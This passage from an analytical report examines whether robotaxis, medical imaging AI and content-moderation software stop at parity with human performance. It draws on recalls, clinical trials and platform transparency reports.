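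After the update, Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November and asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo declined. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

An incident on 12 January 2026 resulted instead from a remote worker's mistake. A Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

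In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The weekly rate could still have fallen, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the period since then could be as long as 50 weeks. For example, if there were ten incidents in the first nine weeks and 11 in the next 45, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than three-quarters.

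Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Outsiders therefore can't do this calculation with real numbers. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

Waymo vehicles shared other weaknesses besides the one involving school buses. In May, NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,791 vehicles because they might drive into standing water on faster roads. In June, NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Both figures count the vehicles with the software, whether or not they had made the mistake.

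### Why a crash rate hardly moves

Waymo's published comparison includes only crashes on ordinary streets. It would leave out an incident in which a car blocked an ambulance, even if the patient died, and a crash in a closed freeway construction zone.

Even a fleet-wide failure that injured people would barely change the total. If ten more injury crashes had happened on the night of the blackout, Waymo's advantage over human drivers as of June 2026 would have been 81% instead of 82%, and that figure would not show that the crashes all happened at once.

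A regulator can measure such failures in other ways, such as by total time stopped. Each of San Francisco's 1,593 stoppages lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours, though some of the cars would have been stuck whoever was driving. For school buses, the natural measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, since most miles involve no school bus.

California already requires robotaxi companies to report stoppages, but Waymo treats its regular figures as confidential and released the December number as an exception. San Francisco had asked the state commission in 2023 to reconsider Waymo's permit, partly because the permit did not require the company to report how often its cars interfered with traffic.

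### Would these failures have happened without a target?

Baidu's cars probably depended on a shared connection, and Waymo's probably depended on the same software and a shared pool of remote workers. Waymo built its fleet with these shared dependencies without a legal target, and a company that aimed for a tenth of the human crash rate could have built its fleet the same way.

A human-baseline target could still do harm by leading developers to think they don't need to protect against these failures. Showing this would require evidence that a developer rejected a precaution, such as more remote staff or a blackout drill, because its crash rate was already good enough. The public record of these incidents contains no such evidence.

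Waymo's public statements come close to the attitude critics fear. The company ended its account of the blackout by citing its record of improving road safety, and told the state commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. It also used a comparison with human drivers to justify continuing to operate near schools. If the law had required only parity in passing school buses, that argument might have been enough. Parity would also have been a very weak standard on the Austin street where five other vehicles passed the bus.

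But Waymo's handling of the fault counts against the claim that developers stop at parity. On 30 October, it decided to send out the correction ahead of its normal schedule, before it began analysing the comparative risk. In December, after every car had the update, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on a recall. The human rate therefore can't have determined whether Waymo fixed the fault, though it may have influenced how urgently the company treated what remained.

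Developers also face consequences for failures that crash rates don't measure. Baidu lost about four months of business in Wuhan after a mass stoppage one evening with no reported injuries. Waymo had to answer to city supervisors, a state commission and two federal agencies. These consequences give a company some reason to prevent another stoppage, but they come only after a failure, and only if someone notices it.

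We can't tell from these reports how often fleets fail together. Reporters cover the spectacular cases, and companies disclose little about the small ones. Even with perfect reporting, if a company had one such event in a year, the 95% confidence interval for its true average would run from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. There is also no comparable figure for human drivers. Nobody counted how many of San Francisco's human drivers blocked intersections during the blackout, or how many ambulances they delayed.

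### Conditions beyond the total

Koopman and Widen would keep positive risk balance as one requirement and add others. Automated vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, such as pedestrians and children, even if total harm falls. The vehicles should not drive in ways that would be negligent for a human driver, or have the kinds of specific dangerous defects that lead to recalls. Developers should follow the industry's own safety engineering standards and address ethical questions, such as who bears the risk while the technology improves.

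Most of these conditions don't involve an average, so a low crash rate can't exempt a company from them. The school-bus fault would have violated at least two of them before any child was hurt. Mass stoppages are harder to cover, because each car in San Francisco was acting cautiously and the failure was in how the company had prepared for many cars needing help at once. Koopman called it an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Engineering standards might cover this if they extend to remote staff and recovery crews. A direct requirement seems more reliable, such as the Chinese draft's rule on lost connections, or the emergency planning Smith recommends for overwhelmed remote assistants and cars that block roads.

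The objection to adding conditions is that each one delays a technology that already prevents injuries. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars avoided about ten injury crashes a week in the spring of 2026. Taking Waymo's entire fleet off the road for four months, as happened to Baidu's in Wuhan, would have meant roughly 180 more injury crashes if people had driven the same miles instead. No one reported an injury from either mass stoppage. Some of the conditions are also vague enough that an opponent could use them to keep a fleet off the road indefinitely. A strict ban on defects would be impossible to meet, since Waymo issued at least three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026.

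This is a strong argument against making every condition a requirement for entry, but a weaker one against conditions on fleets already on the road. Waymo corrected the original school-bus fault without suspending its service. Keeping its cars away from Austin's schools for a few hours a day would have lost only a small part of the benefit.

Whether preventing mass stoppages justifies slowing a fleet's expansion depends on how bad the worst case could be. Suppose a requirement to rehearse blackouts delays expansion enough that ten injury crashes happen that the fleet would have prevented. The requirement would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disaster equivalent to 1,000 such crashes by more than one percentage point. A major earthquake in San Francisco, with traffic signals dark, phone networks overloaded and ambulances needed everywhere, might be such a disaster, but there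 is no good estimate of how much harm a stalled fleet would add.

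## Trials and approvals of medical AI

Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without AI, or have software and doctors read the same images. This makes their comparisons with a human baseline more reliable than those for driverless cars. However, these comparisons don't show what developers would have built under a different target.

### How a non-inferiority trial works

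Before a non-inferiority trial produces any results, the researchers choose a comparator, a main outcome and the margin by which the new method may fall short. At the end they calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two methods. The new method passes if even the least favourable value in that interval is within the margin.

A non-inferiority result is stronger evidence than a finding of "no significant difference" in an ordinary trial, because an ordinary trial with very few patients will rarely find a difference even if one exists. In a non-inferiority trial, having few patients widens the confidence interval, so the new method will usually fail to show non-inferiority.

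Sweden's MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

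The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has a clear screening and before her next one is due. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the trial allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, a margin they chose by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. The control group had about 93 interval cancers, so the margin allowed about 19 more.

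*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below the limit of 1.20. The interval is compatible with effects from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result applies to this software working with these radiologists and doesn't show that the software could replace them.

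Because there were so few interval cancers, the AI group's observed rate had to be at least about 11% lower than the control group's (a ratio of about 0.89 or less) to show that it was not 20% higher. If AI-supported reading had been exactly at parity, it would have had slightly less than a one-in-four chance of passing. A developer that wants to pass a trial like this reliably has to aim well past parity, much as Kalra and Paddock's formula implies for crash rates.

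An interim safety check, after 80,000 women, was far more lenient. It required the AI group to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The AI group found 6.1 and the control group found 5.1, but a system that missed a third of the cancers radiologists usually find could also have passed.

### Tests for parity that found superiority

Radiologists in the MASAI trial found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Gommers and colleagues reported sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

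The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of a benefit to patients than it seems. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so finding 76 more at screening would have raised it to about 78% even with no change in the number of interval cancers. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some of these would never have caused harm.

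*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose to use software from Vara. The software labelled more than half of the mammograms normal and raised an alert when a radiologist cleared one that it rated highly suspicious. The study, called PRAIM, allowed the cancer detection rate to be up to 10% lower with AI, but the rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests with AI.

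But some radiologists used the AI viewer to go through the mammograms labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. This left fewer cancers in the AI group, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for it. Before the correction, the AI group's detection rate was only about 8% higher. The correction seems reasonable, and the result held in several checks, but more than half of the reported advantage depends on it.

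Kelly and colleagues planned in advance to test for superiority if Google's system passed their non-inferiority test on NHS mammograms. Its sensitivity was clearly superior, at 10.4 percentage points above the first reader's. Its specificity was 0.9 points lower, well within the five-point margin. That margin was generous, because the first reader wrongly flagged 4.8% of healthy women and the researchers considered anything below 9.8%, about twice that rate, acceptable for the system.

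| Study | Design | Margin | Main result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised trial | 20% more interval cancers | 12% fewer, not statistically significant |
| PRAIM | Observational study | 10% fewer cancers found | 17.6% more |
| NHS evaluation of Google's system | Past mammograms | 5 points lower sensitivity or specificity | Sensitivity 10.4 points higher, specificity 0.9 points lower |

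Employees of Google and Vara helped write the studies of their own software, while a Swedish charity and public bodies paid for MASAI. Still, all three results are evidence against the claim that developers stop at parity. A company also has a commercial reason to go further, because once its product passes the first test, it can go on to show that the product is better than radiologists.

The maker of Transpara kept improving its software after MASAI began. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the trial version and a later one, available since December 2024, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The share of cancers found at screening that received the top score rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had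 missed, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%.

The software therefore got better at finding the cancers that people already find, but not the ones they miss. This may be partly because the missed cancers are often hard to see on the images. Earlier research cited by Lång and colleagues found that only 20–30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. The new version also gave its top score to 31.4% of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. If software repeats more of radiologists' false alarms as it improves, it will be less useful as a second opinion.

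### Taking the gain as less work

A hospital can use a better classifier to find more cancers, recall fewer women or save radiologists' time. Suppose two radiologists read the mammograms of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. They recall 400 women and find 70 of the cancers. Software then scores the same mammograms. The 300 women with the highest scores include 70 of those with cancer, the top 400 include 76, and the top 1,000 include 88.

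If the hospital recalled women by score alone, a cut-off that flagged 300 women would find as many cancers as the radiologists did, with 100 fewer recalls. A lower cut-off that flagged 400 would recall as many women as the radiologists did and find six more cancers.

The hospital could instead have two radiologists read the 1,000 highest-scoring mammograms and one read the other 9,000. This would cut the number of readings from 20,000 to 11,000. Suppose the single readers miss four cancers that a second reader would have caught, and the software helps radiologists find four more among the top 1,000. The hospital still finds 70 cancers. Anyone who looked only at the hospital's accuracy would conclude that the software was no better than people.

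de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 ways of using one AI tool on the mammograms of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Four of them show how much the results depend on the hospital's choice.

| Use of the AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader after two people | 10.4% more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
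| Second reader if it and the first reader both clear the woman | No change | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
| Second reader whenever it and the first reader agree | One fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
| First two uses combined | 10.4% more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% fewer |

The researchers tested only the extra reader live, and it found 11 cancers that two people had missed. They simulated the setups in the other three rows, partly from the live results, so they couldn't see how radiologists would have behaved if the AI had really replaced a colleague.

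An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, had a similar range of results. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, AI alone found 246, AI with one radiologist found 261, and AI with both found 269 (Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*). A hospital could use this software to replace both radiologists in the initial reading and stay almost at parity, or it could keep both radiologists, add the software and find 8% more cancers.

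MASAI's organisers used much of the AI's benefit to save radiologists' time. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692, which saved around 800 hours at about a minute per reading. The AI group still found more cancers than the control group, so its accuracy didn't stay at parity, but two radiologists using the AI on every mammogram might have found even more.

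The developer often doesn't make this choice. The designers of the MASAI trial decided which scores would get a second reader. In Aberdeen, the vendor supplied four cut-offs, and the evaluators chose how to use them, guided by the preferences of screening staff and women who attend screening. Kelly and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each NHS service, aiming to find as many cancers as possible without creating too much extra work. Individual women have little say, even though those interviewed in Stockholm would have accepted more recalls in exchange for fewer missed cancers.

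Using AI to save time can be the right choice. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, and hours saved on healthy women's mammograms can go to patients who are waiting for a diagnosis. Some programmes save time and improve accuracy as well. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after AI was introduced in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third.

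If a hospital's accuracy stays near the human level after it adopts AI, we can't conclude that the developer stopped improving the software, because the hospital may have used better software to save time. Over time, this could still affect what developers work on. If hospitals mostly pay for saved hours, developers will have more reason to make software that can safely clear healthy women than software that finds the most difficult cancers.

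### When the cut-off stops fitting

A system that passes a test at one time and place may perform quite differently at another. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system alongside the normal service at 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care. The cut-offs they had chosen using mammograms from 2016 were too low by late 2023. At one screening service, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first readers. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

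The researchers wanted the software's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first readers' rate. After about two weeks they raised the cut-offs, which lowered the software's recall rates to 6.7% and 10% at the two services. The first service met the target, but at the second the software still recalled more than twice as many women as human readers did.

The software could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, but the screening services had changed, with newer X-ray machines, a different mix of patients and readers who recalled fewer healthy women. In the older NHS data, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one newer model of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the model it replaced. Changing machines can therefore shift the scores of all a hospital's patients at once, which is the kind of shared failure that the correlation claim describes.

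De Vries and colleagues paused changes to the X-ray machines during their study because of this risk. They had a different shared failure when an error in old hospital software prevented the mammograms of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. This did no harm because two people were reading every mammogram. A hospital that had cut its staff to match the workload reduction from the AI would have had to arrange thousands of extra readings.

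### Bunching among retinopathy systems

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Some software detects it without a doctor reading the images. American developers of this software know roughly what accuracy the FDA has accepted before. If they aim only to pass FDA review, the accuracy of successive systems should cluster just above that level.

The first such system, IDx-DR, had performance goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The FDA authorised it in 2018 and then cleared two other companies' systems, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, as equivalent to systems already on the market. The table compares the results of their main trials with the goals for IDx-DR.

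| System | Sensitivity | Points above 85% | Specificity | Points above 82.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 87.2% | 2.2 | 90.7% | 8.2 |
| EyeArt | 95.5% | 10.5 | 85.0% | 2.5 |
| AEYE-DS | 93.0% | 8.0 | 91.4% | 8.9 |

IDx-DR and EyeArt each passed one goal by no more than three points and the other easily. This might reflect where their makers set the operating point more than how good the classifiers were. AEYE-DS passed both goals by about eight points. There is no sign that the later companies stopped at the first company's goals.

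Three systems are far too few to test for bunching. The trials also enrolled different patients, so a difference of a few points may be only weak evidence about the software. The absence of results below the goals is not evidence of bunching, because the FDA would probably have rejected systems that missed them.

Even a result two points above a goal may reflect caution about chance variation. About 200 people in the IDx-DR trial had the disease. With that many cases, a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would score below 85% about half the time. A system would need a true sensitivity of nearly 89% to have a 95% chance of scoring at least 85%.

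These goals were also not human baselines. The IDx-DR trial judged the software against specialist graders who had more detailed images of each eye, and ordinary eye examinations do badly against that standard. Jennifer Lim and colleagues later compared EyeArt with ophthalmologists. EyeArt detected 96% of diseased eyes and the ophthalmologists detected 28%, though the ophthalmologists raised almost no false alarms. Developers in this field have therefore worked toward fixed goals that were much stricter than parity with an ordinary examination, at least for sensitivity.

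### Which cancers each side misses

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), Transpara and two radiologists independently read the mammograms of 15,356 German women. The software flagged 102 of the 115 cancers that anyone found, compared with about 87 for an average radiologist. By that measure it was far past parity, but its lead varied by type of cancer.

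| Type of cancer | Total | Software | Average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal-A-like, usually slow-growing | 59 | 53 | 40 |
| Other invasive cancers | 40 | 35 | 36 |
| In situ | 16 | 14 | 11 |

The "other" row includes 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that doesn't respond to hormone treatment. The software flagged eight of these and the average radiologist ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten cancers were found only because of the software, and the nine invasive ones were all Luminal-A-like. The software missed 13 cancers that a radiologist caught, including four triple-negative ones. A hospital that compared only the totals would not learn that the software was no better than a radiologist at finding the more dangerous invasive cancers.

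Larger studies are more reassuring. MASAI used what the manufacturer says is the same algorithm, and its AI group had 43 interval cancers that were not Luminal-A, against 59 in the control group. If the software had led radiologists to miss aggressive cancers, we would expect more of these in the AI group. MASAI's results were probably more reassuring because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI. One human reader and the AI found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two had found. High-risk cancers made up 93% of the 231 and 88% of the 40.

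PRAIM's results were more mixed. With AI, radiologists found 68% more in situ cancers but 29% fewer of the highest-grade invasive cancers, which tend to grow fastest. The confidence interval for the second figure almost reaches zero, so the drop may be due to chance, but it is worth checking when the follow-up data arrive.

These studies support a mild version of the failure-mix claim. Software and radiologists miss somewhat different cancers, but both miss triple-negative cancers, and none of these studies found a kind of error that people never make. The difference is useful when software and a radiologist work as a pair.

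That benefit depends on somebody acting on the software's findings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this with 22 readers, who settled the cases that needed further review. Before the review, at least one member of the human-AI pair had flagged 65.4% of cancers, compared with 55.7% for two people. After it, detection fell to 49.2% for the human-AI pair and 48.0% for two people. The reviewers overruled the software on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged, including 80 that doctors had originally found only later.

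The reviewers often had good reason to doubt the software. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the software had marked the wrong place. The final result was still close to parity, although the software had contributed much more than that. This is another way a service can end up near the human baseline even though its developer did not stop there.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

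Radiologists can also trust software too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

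In a hospital, a second reader who saw the same wrong advice would add little protection. But the radiologists in the experiment knew that no patient would suffer from a wrong rating, so they may be more careful at work.

PRAIM's software partly guards against automation bias by showing its alerts only after the radiologist has reached a decision, but it shows its "normal" labels beforehand. Among women whose mammograms the software classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group.

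The labels may have led radiologists to overlook the other 16 or so. The numbers are small enough that chance is a plausible explanation, and the groups weren't randomized. Even if the labels did cause those misses, the alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though a second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers without the alerts. The software probably did much more good than harm, but any harm would have fallen on different women from those it helped.

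*ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), advises that radiologists may overrule AI without explaining why in their report. This protects their independence, but the NHS reviewers' decisions show that correct diagnoses can be lost as a result. Schiaffino and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows the best way to use AI in screening, and call for close monitoring wherever hospitals introduce it.

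Relying on AI may also lower the human baseline. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall. If doctors do lose skill this way, a regulator that keeps updating the human baseline will make the target easier each time, and a developer could stay at parity with software that is getting worse.

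## Company records on content moderation

Companies publish little that would show whether they stop at parity in content moderation. If developers do so anywhere, it should be here, because platforms can measure and adjust their error rates precisely.

### When companies let software act alone

Meta, TikTok and YouTube don't appear to have published any rule that lets software act alone once it matches human reviewers. Meta comes closest. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each new AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after seeing it "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement".

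On paper, this rule is stricter than parity, because a new system has to do better than current methods. But Meta's current methods are a mixture of older software and human reviewers, many of them contractors, so a system could beat the mixture without beating the best reviewers. Meta doesn't say how much better a system has to be or what accuracy benchmarks each model must also meet. The rule does favour continued progress once AI has become the current method, because the next system then has to beat that AI. The standard should therefore not drift downwards as it can in a chain of non-inferiority trials.

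Meta's AI moderation seems to outperform human reviewers by a small margin so far. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a June Financial Times report, says large language models had taken over half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta was aiming for 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. In its internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

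These figures are much like those a company would report if it released software that was only slightly better than people. Waymo's lead over human drivers is far larger. The 13% is an average, though, and Meta is much further ahead in at least one area. Its systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta chose which results to publish, so we can't tell whether most of its systems are only slightly better than people.

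Meta also has a financial reason to switch as soon as software is slightly better. It announced that it will reduce its "reliance on third-party vendors" as it deploys the new systems, according to Social Media Today. The resulting savings are part of the fixed benefit *B* in the economic model. The Financial Times's sources put the savings in the billions of dollars and thought they were the main motive, which Meta denies. Some employees also complained that the company was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta also disputes. Meta has since told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and outsiders can't tell which model the 13% refers to.

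Meta's older approach assessed posts one at a time. *How enforcement technology works* (Meta, 2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. The software acts without a reviewer when the model's confidence is high enough, so nobody needs to know how often people misjudge such posts. YouTube has described a similar practice. TikTok (2024) refers to using "people for context and technology for scale" but doesn't specify how accurate the technology must be.

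European law doesn't set a target either. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* explains that platforms may automate moderation if they are transparent about its use and accuracy.

### Why reviewers make a weak baseline

Unlike whether a crash happened, whether a post is hateful depends on who reads it. *Facebook outlines new machine learning process* (2020) describes how reviewers disagree often enough that Facebook built a system called CLARA to estimate the uncertainty in their decisions. To measure precision, the share of removals that were correct, Meta asks people to label a sample of removed posts. Meta acknowledges in *Precision* that these people make mistakes. Sometimes two of them label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree.

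Labels like these limit how accurate software can appear. Suppose one labeller checks each removed post and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the post broke a rule. If 90% of the software's removals are correct, it will score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If all of them are correct, it will score 90%. A developer could therefore eliminate every wrongful removal and still appear to have stopped at the labeller's level of accuracy. With three independent labellers and a majority vote, the maximum score rises to about 97%.

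The ceiling depends on the software and the labellers making unrelated mistakes, because a model that repeats a labeller's mistake scores better than one that corrects it. Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online, so the models may have learned some of the reviewers' errors.

The company also writes the rules that define a correct answer and trains the people who apply them. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity (its share of all views) rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, so users may have been posting the same things as before.

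Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would help measure prevalence, starting with its next report. In that report, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% within two quarters. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. This is plausible, but if similar models remove posts and count the violations that remain, a violation they fail to detect will be neither removed nor counted.

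Even with perfect labels, precision doesn't measure how many rule-breaking posts a moderator missed. Suppose people publish 100,000 posts in a week and 10,000 of them break the rules. Nine-tenths of the posts are in a majority language and the rest are in a minority language, and rule-breaking is equally common in both.

| | Reviewers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Correct removals | 3,800 | 7,600 |
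| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Violations missed | 6,200 | 2,400 |
| Innocent posts removed, majority language | 180 | 100 |
| Innocent posts removed, minority language | 20 | 300 |

The software has the same precision as the reviewers and finds twice as many violations. It removes a smaller share of innocent posts in the majority language than the reviewers do, but it removes 3.3% of innocent posts in the minority language, 15 times the reviewers' rate. A platform that wanted only to match its reviewers' precision would have no reason to fix this.

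Something similar seems to have happened with Arabic. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), cites documents leaked by former Meta employee Frances Haugen. They showed that the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. EFF gives no human error rate for the same posts, so the figure doesn't show that people would have done better. European reports are unlikely to reveal such a gap today, because platforms have to break down accuracy only by the EU's official languages, which don't include Arabic. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, found that none of the reports it reviewed broke down hate-speech enforcement by country or by the group targeted.

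### YouTube's reviewers go home

When the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its reviewers home in March 2020, the company let software remove far more videos without human review. In August, YouTube explained that it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much. It chose to remove too much, and accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism.

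| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

If reinstatements had risen only in proportion to removals, YouTube would have reinstated about 77,000 videos in the second quarter, less than half the actual number. Users appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the second.

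This is one of the few cases in which a large platform suddenly changed how much its software did without human review, for a reason unrelated to the software's quality. It isn't a clean experiment, because people uploaded different videos during lockdowns, the change began before the first quarter ended, and YouTube changed both who made the decisions and how cautious the software was. The figures also don't measure the benefit, because nobody knows how many dangerous videos would have stayed up if YouTube had removed only what its remaining reviewers could check.

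YouTube had deployed software that it knew was less accurate than its normal process. It partly reversed that decision later that year, when more human reviewers were available, and removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter. YouTube's decisions depended more on the supply of reviewers than on whether the software had reached parity.

### Do error rates keep falling?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) should have made such comparisons routine. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that Article 15 requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. A later regulation specifies accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations found) and requires platforms to explain how they calculated them.

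Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires error rates only for automated tools, not for human reviewers, so a platform can comply without disclosing the human baseline. In 2019, a group of independent experts asked Facebook for the error rates of both its automated tools and its human reviewers. According to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, they also warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy, and Facebook gave a non-committal response.

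TikTok's reports give the longest series for software alone.

| Period | Error rate of TikTok's automated moderation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 6% | Appealed videos and ads that TikTok reinstated |
| October to December 2023 | 1.4% | Decisions on videos and ads that TikTok overturned |
| July to December 2024 | 0.88% | TikTok's "accuracy rate" |
| January to June 2025 | 0.8% | TikTok's "accuracy rate" |
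| July to December 2025 | 2.4% | Comments included for the first time |

The drop from 6% to 1.4% coincided with a change in how TikTok defined its error rate. TikTok first counted the share of appealed items that it reinstated, then switched to the share of enforcement decisions that it overturned. For comparison, YouTube's error rate in the spring of 2020 would have been 50% by TikTok's first definition and 1.4% by the second.

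The first definition probably overstates errors, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The second probably understates them, because it counts unchallenged wrongful removals as correct.

From late 2023 to the first half of 2025, TikTok's error rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. Over part of that period, the share of violating videos that software removed rose from 62% to 80%. If TikTok kept the same definition, this is some evidence that accuracy continued to improve as automation spread. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the last rise in accuracy, from 99.12% to 99.2%, as a continued improvement, but a slight fall in the number of people who appeal could also have caused it.

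Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok counted comments for the first time in the second half of 2025, when total removals rose from 27.8 million to 112 million. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with earlier ones. The error rate tripled to 2.4%, but this may only mean that comments are harder to judge than videos. Software handled 93.8% of the violating content, so that rate implies about 2.5 million wrong decisions, compared with at most 220,000 in the previous half-year.

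TikTok cut its human moderators for the EU from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). It may have used better software to save labour, as some hospitals do, but its reports don't show whether the software had matched the moderators' performance before the cuts.

Comparing companies is harder still. PPC Land's *1,000 Meta staff process 61.4M content actions* gives Meta's "automation overturn rate" for 2024 as 7.47%, more than eight times TikTok's error rate in the second half of that year. Meta may have made more mistakes, or its users may have found it easier to appeal. It is also unclear which decisions software made. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded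 no fully automated actions in the EU's database.

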